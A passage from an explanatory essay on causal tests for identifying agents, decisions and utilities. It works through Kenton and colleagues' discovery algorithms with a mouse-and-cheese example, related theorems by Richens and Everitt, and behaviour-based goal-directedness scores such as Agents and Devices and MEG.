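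In one equilibrium of this game, nobody goes to university and the firm hires everyone without a degree. Its policy for graduates could be anything, because it never meets one. If somebody forces one worker to go to university after these policies are in place, the worker's expected payoff is 5 times the firm's probability of hiring a graduate, minus an average cost of 1.5, which could be anywhere from −1.5 to 3.5. If instead a law sends every worker to university, and the firm knows about the law when it chooses its policy, the firm gains 0.5 on average by hiring a graduate and loses 0.5 by refusing one. It therefore hires them all, and the worker's expected payoff is 3.5.

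Hammond and colleagues assume that either all agents know about a change or none do. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) allows for changes that only some agents know about. A modeller could then ask what would happen if the share of hard workers fell and only the firm found out.

### Drawing the arrows

Algorithm 1 begins with a method called *leave-one-out causal discovery*. To decide whether an arrow should run from W to V, the experimenter fixes all the other variables, Y, at some values y. The experimenter then sets W first to one value, w, and then to another, w′, and compares how V behaves. Let $P_{y,w}(V)$ be the distribution of V under the settings y and w. The experimenter draws the arrow if

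$$P_{y,w}(V) \neq P_{y,w'}(V)$$

for at least one choice of y, w and w′. The name refers to V, the one variable that the experimenter leaves alone.

The mouse example has six variables, counting mechanisms, so there are 30 ordered pairs to test. The experimenter finds seven arrows: D → X and X → U, one from each mechanism to its own variable, and arrows from $\tilde X$ and $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$. Fixing the other variables prevents indirect effects from showing up as arrows. For example, changing the mouse's policy normally changes where the mouse ends up, but not when the experimenter also sets D by turning the mouse around, so there is no arrow from $\tilde D$ to X.

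The experimenter may have to try several values of the fixed variables. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the mouse has no reason to respond to the ice, and an experimenter who tested the ice only under those conditions would miss the arrow from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$.

The method also works when the mechanisms form a loop, as when two agents adapt to each other. The experimenter fixes one agent's policy and watches how the other responds, which is easy in a simulation but hard with people. Kenton and colleagues note that other discovery algorithms may need fewer experiments but usually require stronger assumptions.

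The modeller has to say beforehand which variables are mechanisms and which are object-level. Algorithm 1 checks that the arrows fit this division and reports an error if, for instance, two mechanisms act directly on the same object-level variable.

### Terminal edges

At this stage the graph shows that the mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese, but not whether the mouse cares where it ends up or only wants to eat. To find out, the experimenter cuts a variable off from its effects and checks whether the mouse still adapts.

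For example, the experimenter can cut the mouse's position off from the cheese by holding a lottery after each run and giving the mouse cheese if it wins, wherever it is. Kenton and colleagues call this a *structural mechanism intervention*. It sets the mechanism of a variable V so that V no longer depends on its direct causes, $pa_V$:

$$P(V \mid pa_V, do(\tilde V = \tilde v)) = P(V \mid do(\tilde V = \tilde v)).$$

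The experimenter has to run the lottery every time, so that the mouse can learn that its position no longer matters.

An arrow from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$ is a terminal edge if it meets two conditions:

- **W matters for itself.** $\tilde V$ can still respond to $\tilde W$ after the experimenter has cut W off from everything it directly affects.
- **V responds for the sake of its effects.** $\tilde V$ stops responding to $\tilde W$ once the experimenter has cut V off from everything it directly affects.

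Without the condition on V, Algorithm 2 could misclassify an ordinary physical dependence as a choice. Suppose a cooler keeps the cheese fresh, and moving the cooler along with the cheese changes how well the frost holds a print. The mechanism of the mouse's tracks then responds to the location of the cheese. The tracks have no effects in the model to cut, so this response continues, which means the edge isn't terminal and the tracks aren't a decision.

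Algorithm 2 uses the terminal edges to label the variables. If a terminal edge runs from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$, then V is a decision and W is a utility. Any variable whose mechanism has no terminal edge is a chance node. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if a path of terminal edges connects their mechanisms, regardless of the edges' directions.

Kenton and colleagues apply this rule to an agent that makes two decisions in a row, each of which a human may override. Terminal edges run from the mechanism of the single utility to both policies, so the algorithm assigns both decisions to one agent. The policies also respond to how the human overrides decisions, but the edges for that response aren't terminal, because overrides matter to the agent only through their effect on its utility. In a learning system where one component chooses actions and another scores them, the same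 rule identifies two agents, since each component has its own utility.

### The mouse, worked through

If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If it goes left, the probability is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. The advantage of going right is the difference between the two,

$$(2p - 1)(2q - 1).$$

Right is therefore better when p and q are both above one half or both below it, and left is better when one is above and the other is below. If either is exactly one half, the choice makes no difference.

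| p (keeps its footing) | q (cheese on the right) | Success going right | Success going left | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |

With q fixed at 0.9, lowering p from 0.75 to 0.25 makes the mouse switch from right to left, so there is an arrow from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$. With p fixed at 0.75, lowering q from 0.9 to 0.1 has the same effect, so there is also an arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$.

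No arrow runs into $\tilde X$, which describes how the mouse's position depends on its choice. Moving the cheese to the left makes the mouse end up on the left more often, but it doesn't change $\tilde X$, because the ice is exactly as slippery as before.

Next, the experimenter hands out the cheese by lottery, so that X no longer affects U. If the mouse wins half the time wherever it is, both choices succeed with probability 0.5, whether p is 0.75 or 0.25. With any other lottery odds, the two choices would still be equally likely to succeed. The mouse no longer has a reason to respond to the ice, so the arrow from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$ disappears, which means it was not terminal.

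The arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$ passes this test automatically, because U affects nothing else in the model and there is nothing to cut. The second condition requires the arrow to disappear when D is cut off from X. To cut D off, the experimenter could tilt the floor so that the mouse always slides into the right-hand square, whichever way it sets off. Moving the cheese from right to left now lowers the mouse's chance of getting it from 0.9 to 0.1, but the mouse can't do anything about it, so its policy stays the same. The arrow therefore disappears, which means it is terminal.

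The only terminal edge runs from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$, so Algorithm 2 labels D a decision and U a utility, and leaves X as a chance node. A person would have drawn the same diagram from the description. The modeller who labelled the mouse's position, X, as the decision was wrong, because the mechanism of X doesn't respond to anything.

The labels depend on the mouse's preferences. If the mouse liked the right-hand square because it was warm, and didn't care about cheese, it would still go left when the ice had p = 0.25, even after the experimenter had started the lottery. The arrow from $\tilde X$ would then be terminal, and X would be the utility. The clockwork toy that can only turn right would not respond to the ice or the cheese, so its graph has no arrows between mechanisms. The algorithm therefore labels every node a chance node and finds no agent.

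Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that anything can be described as an agent that cares about nothing, and this applies to the toy. They count a mechanism as an agent, relative to a given utility function, if it responds rationally under all settings of the other mechanisms. If the utility is constant, every response is rational, so every mechanism counts as an agent. Such a description makes no false predictions only because it makes no substantive ones. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings. Kenton and colleagues' procedure excludes the toy for much the same reason, since it draws an arrow only where something responds.

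### When the labels are certain to be right

Kenton and colleagues prove that if a system satisfies five assumptions, applying Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 recovers its true diagram, including which variables belong to which agent. In plain words, the assumptions are:

1. **Agents are connected and separate.** Each agent has at least one decision and one utility. Causal paths from decisions to utilities tie together everything that belongs to an agent, and no two agents share a utility.
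2. **Agents optimise.** Whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms, every agent takes it into account and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility in every situation that could arise, given what the other agents do.
3. **Agents don't switch without a reason.** If several policies are equally good, an agent always picks the one that comes first in some fixed order.
4. **Nothing else behaves like a policy.** Only the mechanisms of decisions have incoming terminal edges.
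5. **The experimenter can make any change.** For every variable, the experimenter can bring about any deterministic dependence on its direct causes, or any constant value if it has none.

The mouse calculation relied on the third assumption. When the cheese came by lottery, both choices were equally good, and a mouse that switched between them at random might have appeared to respond to the ice.

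The proof that the algorithms find every real decision resembles the mouse experiment. The first assumption guarantees a path from the decision to one of the agent's utilities. The fifth lets the experimenter make the utility copy the decision along this path, as in the proof about control incentives, so an optimising agent chooses 1. If the experimenter then reverses the last step, so that choosing 0 gives a utility of 1, the agent switches to 0. Its policy therefore responds to the utility's mechanism, and this response doesn't depend on any effects the utility might have. But if the experimenter cuts the decision off from its effects, all policies become equally good, and by the third assumption the agent stops responding. The edge is therefore terminal.

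The proof must also show that no other variable is mislabeled as a utility. Suppose W is not a utility and the experimenter has cut it off from everything it affects. Changing the mechanism of W then does not affect any agent's expected utility, so no agent changes its policy, and no terminal edge can start at $\tilde W$.

The remaining part, that only decisions get the label "decision", follows almost immediately from the fourth assumption, so it comes close to assuming the answer. The theorem is therefore better evidence that the procedure will find the agents in a system than that everything it finds is an agent. Consistent with this, Kenton and colleagues say informally that the procedure will find a decision if the model includes a utility or a variable on the way to one, the agent cares enough about that variable, and the experimenter can make changes that alter the agent's best policy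 and that the agent can respond to. Under these weaker conditions, the procedure may also label some other variables as decisions.

The theorem also assumes that the experimenter knows the exact probabilities that result from every intervention, whereas real experiments give estimates. The fifth assumption requires more control than most experimenters have outside a simulation. Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption the most restrictive because it excludes cases such as a person and a robot who share a goal.

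Jørgensen and colleagues object to having utility nodes at all. Suppose one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible, and another wants as few as possible. A model with a utility node for each agent then breaks the rule that variables should be logically independent. Jørgensen and colleagues instead define each agent's utility as a function of the ordinary variables, so both agents can care about the same variable, the number of bicycles. The drawback is that the modeller has to specify a candidate utility function before testing whether something is an agent, whereas Kenton and colleagues' procedure can identify what an agent cares about from the list of variables.

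### Checking a diagram drawn by hand

Running every experiment is often impractical. If a modeller already has a diagram that looks right, Algorithm 3 can use it to derive the arrows that Algorithm 1 should find. The modeller can then test some of those arrows, on the real system or in a thought experiment.

The algorithm relies on Koller and Milch's account of when a player needs to know another player's policy. In their example, Alice wants to build a patio with an ocean view, but a tree in Bob's garden is in the way, and she considers poisoning it. Bob can't tell whether she has poisoned the tree, but he can see whether it is getting sick and can pay for a tree doctor, who may save it. Alice needs to know Bob's policy, because poisoning the tree is less likely to work if he would call the doctor. Bob doesn't need to know Alice's policy, because he can see whether the tree is sick, and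 in this example a sick tree is equally likely to die whether or not Alice poisoned it.

Koller and Milch's criterion, *s-reachability*, uses only the graph to determine whether the mechanism of a variable V matters to an agent choosing D. The test starts by adding a new direct cause of V to represent its mechanism. V is s-reachable from D if, given D and everything the agent knows when choosing it, an open path connects the new cause to any of the agent's utilities that D can affect.

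A path is open unless a variable on it blocks it. A variable that is a link in a causal chain, or a common cause of its two neighbours, blocks the path if it is known. A variable where two arrows meet blocks the path unless it, or something it affects, is known. In the tree example, the path from Alice's policy to Bob's utility runs through the tree's sickness, which Bob knows about, so it is blocked. The path from Bob's policy to Alice's utility is open because it runs through the doctor's visit and the tree's survival, and Alice knows neither when she decides whether to poison the tree.

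A player who sees another player's action may still need to know that player's policy. In a card game that Koller and Milch describe, one player looks at a card and decides whether to bet. A second player sees the bet but not the card, then bets too. The second player needs to know the first player's policy because a bet is stronger evidence of a good card if the first player bets only on good cards than if they always bet. In the graph, arrows from the first player's policy and from the card meet at the first bet. Because the second player knows about that bet, the path from the policy through the bet to the card, and on to the second player's winnings, is open.

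Koller and Milch applied the criterion only to decisions. Hammond and colleagues extended it to the mechanisms of chance and utility nodes, and showed that the result can depend on how rational choice is defined. In the job market example, workers know whether they themselves are hard-working, so the share of hard workers in the population shouldn't affect what any of them does, as long as the firm's policy is fixed. But if rationality requires only a policy with the highest expected utility overall, the share does affect which policies count as rational, because when there are no hard workers, any rule for what a hard worker would do is equally good. Kenton and colleagues avoid this by requiring the best choice even in situations that never arise.

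Algorithm 3 applies s-reachability to every decision in the diagram. If V is s-reachable from D, it draws an arrow from $\tilde V$ to $\tilde D$. It makes the arrow terminal if V is one of the agent's utilities and a causal path leads from D to V without passing through another of that agent's utilities. In the usual diagram of the mouse, an open path leads from a new cause of X, through X, to U, and a new cause of U acts on U directly. The algorithm therefore draws arrows from $\tilde X$ and $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$, and only the one from $\tilde U$ is terminal, which matches the experimental results.

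Another diagram treats the mouse's position, X, as the decision and the direction in which it sets off, D, as something it observes first. For this diagram, Algorithm 3 draws a terminal edge from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde X$ and no arrows into $\tilde D$. If the diagram were right, moving the cheese would change how the mouse's position depends on its direction, but the mouse would still tend to set off to the right. When an experimenter moves the cheese, the mouse instead changes the direction in which it sets off, and its position depends on that direction as before, so a single experiment is enough to reject the diagram.

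If a policy responds where the diagram has no arrow, then either the diagram or one of the assumptions is wrong. A missing response is weaker evidence, because s-reachability shows only that a mechanism matters in *some* system with the same graph. For example, the mouse ignores the ice when the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, even though the diagram is correct. An experimenter should therefore vary the other mechanisms too before rejecting a diagram because of a missing response.

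Kenton and colleagues also prove that, under their five assumptions, applying Algorithm 3 to an influence diagram and then Algorithm 2 to the result gives back the original diagram. Applying Algorithm 2 to a mechanised graph and then Algorithm 3 to the result gives back the original graph only if, in addition, every mechanism with an incoming arrow has an incoming terminal edge. Otherwise some arrows are lost, because an influence diagram cannot show that the mechanism of a chance or utility node depends on another mechanism. For example, suppose a system recommends content based on predicted clicks, and its designers trained the prediction on the behaviour of past users. A change in how users react to content then also changes the system's utility, but the influence diagram omits the arrow that represents this dependence in the mechanised graph.

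## When the adaptation test gives a wrong or unclear answer

Lowering p, the probability that the mouse keeps its footing, from 0.75 to 0.25 makes the mouse change direction, but lowering it to 0.6 doesn't. If the cheese is on the right nine times in ten, then at p = 0.6 going right succeeds with probability 0.58 and going left with 0.42, so the mouse still goes right. An experimenter who compared only p = 0.75 and p = 0.6 would draw no arrow from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$ and wrongly conclude that the mouse ignores the ice. At p = 0.4 the two probabilities swap, and the mouse goes left.

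### Changes that are too small

An optimal policy often changes in jumps. Kenton and colleagues show that the mouse's best choice changes only where p crosses 0.5, so the mouse chooses the same way at every setting on the same side of 0.5. An experimenter who can only salt the ice, and so can only raise p, will never see a response. Their proof avoids this problem by assuming that the experimenter can also set p to 1 or 0.

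The experimenter can start with the most extreme settings available. If the mouse's policy differs between p = 1 and p = 0, repeatedly halving the interval finds the switch point to within 0.01 in seven steps. If the policy is the same at both extremes, the experimenter should move the cheese and try again, in case it was equally likely to be on either side.

Real agents are rarely optimal, which makes the switch point harder to see. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gives a formula for a choice between two actions that succeed with probabilities $u_L$ and $u_R$. If the agent picks the worse action with probability w, its regret, meaning the share of the achievable success that it gives up, is

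$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{|u_L - u_R|}{\max\{u_L, u_R\}}.$$

At p = 0.51, going right succeeds with probability 0.508 and going left with probability 0.492, so a mouse that always went left would have a regret of only about 3%. At p = 1, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and a mouse with the same regret would go left less than 4% of the time. Extreme values of p are therefore best for detecting a response, because near the switch point even a nearly optimal mouse may go either way.

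### What a switch point reveals

An experimenter can also use a switch point to learn about the environment by watching only the mouse's choices. Suppose p stays at 0.75 and the experimenter doesn't know q, the probability that the cheese is on the right. On each run, the experimenter puts the cheese on the left with probability α and otherwise leaves it where it is, so it is on the right with probability (1 − α)q. A mouse that knows about this arrangement switches from right to left when (1 − α)q falls to 0.5. If it switches at α = 4/9, then q must be 0.5 ÷ (5/9) = 0.9.

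Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a theorem based on this device. It concerns an agent that knows how somebody has changed its environment and responds with the best policy for the new conditions, without further training. If the agent can do this for a large enough set of changes, its policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its utility. In that sense, the agent must have learned a causal model.

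Their proof mixes two changes that lead the agent to prefer different actions. Expected utility changes linearly with the proportions of the mixture, so if there are only two actions, the agent is indifferent between them at exactly one point. An experimenter who knows the utility function can use that point to solve for an unknown probability.

*Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives an example in which an agent earns 1 for correctly guessing a hidden variable Y, which is either 0 or 1. The experimenter wants to know whether another variable, W, affects Y. When the experimenter sets W to 0, the agent guesses 0. The experimenter then sets W to 0 with probability s and otherwise sets Y to 1. The agent switches to guessing 1 when s falls to 5/7. At that point both guesses are equally likely to be correct, so the probability that Y is 0 when W is set to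 0 is 0.5 ÷ (5/7) = 0.7. The same search with W set to 1 gives a probability of 0.1. Since the two probabilities differ, W affects Y.

The theorem assumes a single decision and a single utility function, which the experimenter knows. The agent must handle every mixture of "local" changes, which alter a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing it or flipping it. Richens and Everitt consider only local changes because a change that made Y depend on W would create a loop if W already depended on Y. They also assume that no single policy is best in every environment, and they exclude a negligible set of finely tuned cases. For example, if W changes only how widely Y varies around a fixed average, it may not affect expected utility or, as a result, the agent's choices. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the experimenter can still recover an approximate model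 but may miss weak causal links.

The result also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the utility through other variables. This excludes the mouse, which gets its cheese by changing its position. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this restriction, and *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) has since proved a version for agents whose actions affect their environment. The shorter paper with the guessing example still requires the decision to affect the utility directly, even if it also acts through other variables, so it doesn't cover the mouse either.

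These results don't identify the decision, because they start from a diagram that already labels it. They use a known agent to discover the mechanisms around it, which is the reverse of the adaptation test. The test can use their search method, but their guarantees don't apply to it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, adds that the theorem doesn't show whether or how the agent represents the causal model internally.

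Levine also states an open problem that matters for experiments on a real mouse. The proof assumes unlimited access to the agent's exact policy, but an experimenter usually sees one action at a time. The open problem is how many experiments it would take to recover the graph, and the probabilities to within a given error, from sampled actions, and how that number grows with the agent's regret. Levine suggests starting with diagrams that have only two variables.

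### Two agents with one goal

In an *assistance game*, a human and a robot share a utility that depends on preferences only the human knows. Each makes two decisions, and the robot can learn about the preferences by watching the human. Kenton and colleagues believe that their first algorithm produces the correct graph of which mechanisms respond to which. Their second algorithm then assigns all four decisions to one agent, because terminal edges connect the shared utility to all four policies.

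The mistake matters because a single agent would choose all four policies together, whereas two agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, like friends who wait for each other at different entrances. Someone relying on the merged diagram might assume that the robot will interpret the human's actions exactly as the human intends.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition called *sufficient recall* might separate the two. A graph meets it if the arrows among each agent's own policies never form a loop. In the assistance game, the robot needs to know the human's policy to infer preferences from actions, and the human needs to know how the robot will respond, so the arrows between their policies form a loop. A single agent that remembers what it knew and did earlier doesn't need to work out its own past policy, so a loop among the policies of a supposed single agent suggests that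 it may be two.

They leave the details to future work. The rule would presumably also count a forgetful person as two agents, and it would not separate two agents who take turns and see everything the other has seen and done. An experimenter who already knows which agent makes each decision can avoid the problem. For a cooperative game with a shared utility, Ceriscioli and Mohan give one agent a fixed policy, treat its decision as a chance node, and study only the other agent's responses.

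### An agent that works through someone else's policy

The procedure can also miss an agent. Suppose a busker plays outside a café, and each evening, before the busker starts, the owner decides whether to open the terrace. The café's takings depend on both the music and the terrace, while the busker's tips depend only on whether the terrace is open. The choice of song therefore can't affect that evening's tips. But the owner learns what the busker usually plays, so the busker can gain an audience by playing quietly every night.

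Kenton and colleagues describe a graph with this structure. Their procedure correctly identifies the agent in the owner's position, but labels both the busker's choice and the busker's tips as chance nodes. Their theorem doesn't cover this case, because it requires a causal path from each agent's decisions to that agent's utility. The experiment also hides the busker's motive, because the experimenter tests whether the busker responds to a change in how people tip while holding everything else fixed, including the owner's policy. Playing quietly then gains the busker nothing, so the busker has no reason to respond.

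They leave open which agents learn to use this kind of influence and how to extend the algorithm to find them. A modeller could try letting the owner's policy vary freely while changing how people tip, or including two evenings in the graph instead of one. With two evenings, Monday's song affects the owner's decision on Tuesday, which affects Tuesday's tips, so the graph now has the path from decision to utility that the procedure needs.

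### Thermostats, trained networks and language models

A thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold. If somebody connects it to an air conditioner instead, it will turn on the cooling when the room gets cold and make it colder. Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat as an agent, because it doesn't adapt to this change. But they do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the air conditioner.

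The same distinction applies to reinforcement learning. Suppose engineers train a neural network to play the mouse and then freeze it. If an experimenter then moves the cheese to the left, the network will still go right, so the causal graph has no arrows into its policy. If the engineers retrain the network after each change, the arrows appear. The experimenter must therefore say whether the changes come before or after training.

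Kenton and colleagues see this as an insight as well as an inconvenience, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them. But the agency may then belong to something far removed from the system under study. A commenter on their forum post about the paper asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Kenton and colleagues replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution. They would like a separate account of "proper agents", meaning agents in their own right. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, while an ant probably wouldn't quite. Kenton and colleagues described these ideas as half-developed.

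Language models make the distinction harder to apply. Consider three systems whose weights no longer change:

- **A network that always turns left**, because the cheese was always there in training. It doesn't respond when the cheese moves.
- **A network that sees the cheese and heads for it.** It goes to the right place when the cheese moves, but by the same rule as before. If the ice started carrying it the opposite way, it would still set off towards the cheese and miss it.
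- **A language model that controls a character in a simulated world.** If somebody lowers the gravity, the model may notice that objects fall slowly, reason about what has changed, and move differently.

The third system seems to adapt to a change in what its actions do, even though its training is over. Whether it passes the test depends on what the modeller calls its policy. If the policy is the complete rule that maps everything the system has read so far to its next action, the policy never changes and the system fails, as the thermostat does. If the policy is the rule the system follows once it has inferred what its world is like, the policy changes when gravity does and the system passes.

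The second reading fits better with how Kenton and colleagues treat their slot-machine program, which forms its policy during the early rounds even if its code stays the same. The early part of a language model's transcript can play the same role as those rounds. Richens and Everitt likewise count an agent as adapting if it takes a description of the change as input and responds well without retraining. So frozen weights alone don't show that a system isn't an agent. A claim that a system passed or failed the test should specify which rule the experimenter measured and how much opportunity the system had to discover the change.

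### The split between variables and mechanisms

The modeller also decides which variables are object-level and which are mechanisms. In comments on the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, Leventov objects that the formalism does not determine this choice. For example, their diagram of a recommender system shows the system's model of the user as an object-level variable, but Leventov regards it as the mechanism for the user's original tastes.

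Leventov also doubts that policies stay fixed during a single interaction, since people can change their policy after one event and others can anticipate this. A graph of such a case would need arrows from object-level variables to mechanisms, but Algorithm 1 reports an error if it finds any. Another commenter objected more generally that applying the test to a physical system requires first deciding what counts as a policy, and that there may be no objectively right answer. This commenter thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to provide a way of doing it.

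*Measuring Goal-Directedness* points out that the test's result can depend on which variables the modeller treats as mechanism variables. The model of the mouse contains an agent when it includes mechanism variables, but an essentially identical model without them does not. For instance, a modeller could treat the slipperiness of the ice and the usual location of the cheese as ordinary variables that the mouse observes. The mouse would then follow one unchanging rule with two extra inputs, so it would not appear to adapt. The paper avoids the problem by defining its own measure on ordinary causal graphs.

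In response to the second commenter, Kenton and colleagues agreed that their formalism relies on dividing the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms. They said they should have given more prominence to the slot-machine example, which shows how repetition can supply this division. Variables that occur anew in each round are object-level, and those that govern the rounds are mechanisms. This works well for a mouse that runs the same course a thousand times, but less well for a government negotiating a treaty or a language model in the middle of a long conversation, because the modeller still has to decide what would count as another round.

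### A verdict without degrees

Algorithm 1 draws an arrow if a policy differs at all between any two settings. Suppose one mouse always goes right at p = 1 and left at p = 0, while another always goes right at p = 1 and goes right 99% of the time at p = 0. The algorithm draws an arrow from the ice to the policy for both mice. Searching more settings helps to find real agents, but it also makes it more likely that a system will be labelled an agent because of one odd response.

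Leventov and Levine both think agency comes in degrees. Levine puts a thermostat at one end, a chess program further along and a human being beyond that. Kenton and colleagues' procedure provides no such scale, but an experimenter can report more than the label. For example, a sluggish mouse might not switch from right to left until p falls to 0.3. Just above that point, it gets the cheese with probability 0.34, when going left would give it 0.66. It has the same graph as an optimal mouse, but its switch point and its losses show how poorly it adapts. Graded measures replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score for how well a goal predicts behaviour.

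### The number of experiments

Suppose the mouse's mechanisms can be any deterministic functions. Its position can then copy its choice, reverse it, always be left, or always be right, so $\tilde X$ has four possible values. $\tilde U$ also has four. To test for an arrow from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$, the experimenter fixes D, X, U and $\tilde U$, which have 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 combinations of values. For each combination, the experimenter compares the six pairs of values of $\tilde X$, which makes up to 192 comparisons for one arrow. The experimenter can stop at the first difference, but has to make all 192 comparisons to establish that there is no arrow. Checking all 30 possible arrows could take 2,752 comparisons.

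A modeller who trusts the split between variables and mechanisms needs to train the mouse only 16 times. Changing D, X or U on a single run can't affect a policy that the mouse has already learned, so only the two mechanisms matter. Training the mouse once under each of their 16 combinations is enough to find every arrow into its policy and to tell which are terminal. In 12 of the 16, however, the mouse's choice makes no difference to its utility, so the results depend on the assumption that an indifferent agent doesn't switch at random. Noisy measurements can also mislead the experimenter, who should expect about ten false alarms if each of 192 comparisons has a 5% chance of showing a difference by accident.

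The amount of computation also rises quickly as the model grows. Adding the mouse's tracks in the frost and their mechanism raises the number of comparisons from 192 to 1,536. When asked on the forum, Kenton and colleagues estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs does grow that way, but their leave-one-out method also runs through every setting of the remaining variables for each pair.

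They also suggested merging variables to make the model smaller. They expected that merging could change the number of agents and the labels, but not whether the procedure finds any agent at all. They had no results to confirm this. However, a model that kept only the mouse's choice and its tracks would contain no agent, so merging is safe only if the smaller model keeps something the agent cares about.

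Kenton and colleagues mainly replied that the test doesn't have to be practical. They said that nobody can yet run an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment, and that the test is valuable mostly because somebody could carry it out in principle, which makes claims about agents more precise. When a commenter objected that the paper repeatedly refers to experiments, empirical data and real systems, they conceded that they had put their reply slightly too strongly. Their position is more convincing for a dispute about one arrow than for a search through a large system. Two people who disagree about whether the mouse cares where it ends up can settle it with a few well-chosen changes to the ice and the cheese.

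## Scoring candidate decisions from behaviour alone

An investigator may have a log of what a deployed system did, but no way to retrain it or change what its actions lead to. The adaptation test requires such changes. The investigator can still ask whether a description in terms of goals predicts the log better than one that doesn't mention goals.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this question into a calculation. It describes a *device* by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an *agent* by a goal, assuming the agent usually takes the best action for reaching that goal. The device description works better for a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain its parabolic path. For the move-choosing network in the Go program AlphaGo, "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of the network's weights. A thermostat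 is a borderline case, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

The calculation begins by giving the two kinds of description equal probability. For each kind, it averages over all the candidate descriptions to find how probable the recorded actions were, given the inputs. If the average is $M_g$ for agents and $M_d$ for devices, Bayes' rule gives

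$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{record}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

Averaging penalises flexibility, because a family of rules that could fit almost any record gives a low probability to each one.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices choose each move from the previous move and what is directly in front of the triangle, which allows more than 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. The agents have four possible goals, one for each balloon, and sometimes make mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds favoured an agent by about 900 to one. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because a device would have been unlikely to get there. After 100 random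 moves, the probability of a device was 0.92, although neither description predicted the moves well.

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections. The method uses only a system's behaviour, so it may classify the rock that happens to fit the pipe as an agent. It also fails when the system makes a single binary choice, because no goal can be shorter to describe than "go right".

A calculation that is in neither paper makes the second objection exact. Suppose a mouse always faces the same situation and goes right on k of n runs. The device description has one unknown, the probability of going right, and the agent description has one unknown, the probability of making a mistake. If every value of these probabilities is equally likely beforehand, both descriptions give the record the same probability, k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. The probability that the mouse is an agent therefore stays at its starting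 value of one half, however many runs are recorded.

The tie can be broken if the mouse sees where the cheese is. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese in all 20 runs, with the cheese on each side ten times. A device needs a separate rule for each side, so its average is 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121. An agent whose only possible goal is cheese has an average of 1/21, so the odds are nearly six to one in favour of the agent.

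### A score for one choice

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* uses a score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) instead of comparing two descriptions. The modeller picks any variable in a causal model as a candidate decision, along with a candidate utility, and measures how much better than chance the utility predicts the decision.

In the paper's example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right. The mouse sees the cheese and steps towards it with probability 0.8. There is no ice. The candidate decision is the step, and the candidate utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

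For each attainable average utility, the modeller finds the most random policy that attains it. Randomness means entropy, the average of −log of the probability that the policy gives to the action taken. Choosing the most random policy assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and level of success. Including every level of success allows for clumsy agents as well as perfect ones.

When there is one decision, each of these policies chooses an option d with a probability proportional to

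$$\exp(\beta \cdot E[U \mid d, pa_D]),$$

where $pa_D$ is what the agent knows. The number β measures rationality. At β = 0 the policy is completely random, and as β grows it approaches the optimal one.

Write $\Pi_U$ for the set of all these policies and $|D|$ for the number of options at a decision D. The score of the actual policy π is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} E_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi'(D \mid pa_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right].$$

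For the mouse, the best predictor also assigns probability 0.8 to a step towards the cheese, which corresponds to β = log 2. Its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives log ½ = −0.69, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would be perfectly predictable and score 0.69, the maximum for one binary choice.

The paper proves three properties of the score:

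- **The units of utility don't matter.** Adding a constant to the utility, or multiplying it by any number except zero, leaves the set of policies unchanged, so the score stays the same. An older method that fixes β at 1 lacks this property, and doubling the utility makes the same mouse look more goal-directed. Because the number can be negative, a mouse that avoids the cheese with probability 0.8 also scores 0.19. The paper suggests adding a minus sign for anyone who wants to tell the two mice apart.
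- **The score has limits.** It is never below 0, because the completely random policy is always among the predictors. It is never above the sum of log |D| over all decisions, because no log probability exceeds 0. A random policy scores 0, and a policy reaches the maximum if it is the only optimal one or the only worst one.
- **There is no goal-directedness without influence.** If the decisions can't affect the utility, every policy attains the same average. The most random of them is the completely random policy, so the score is 0.

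### Many decisions in a row

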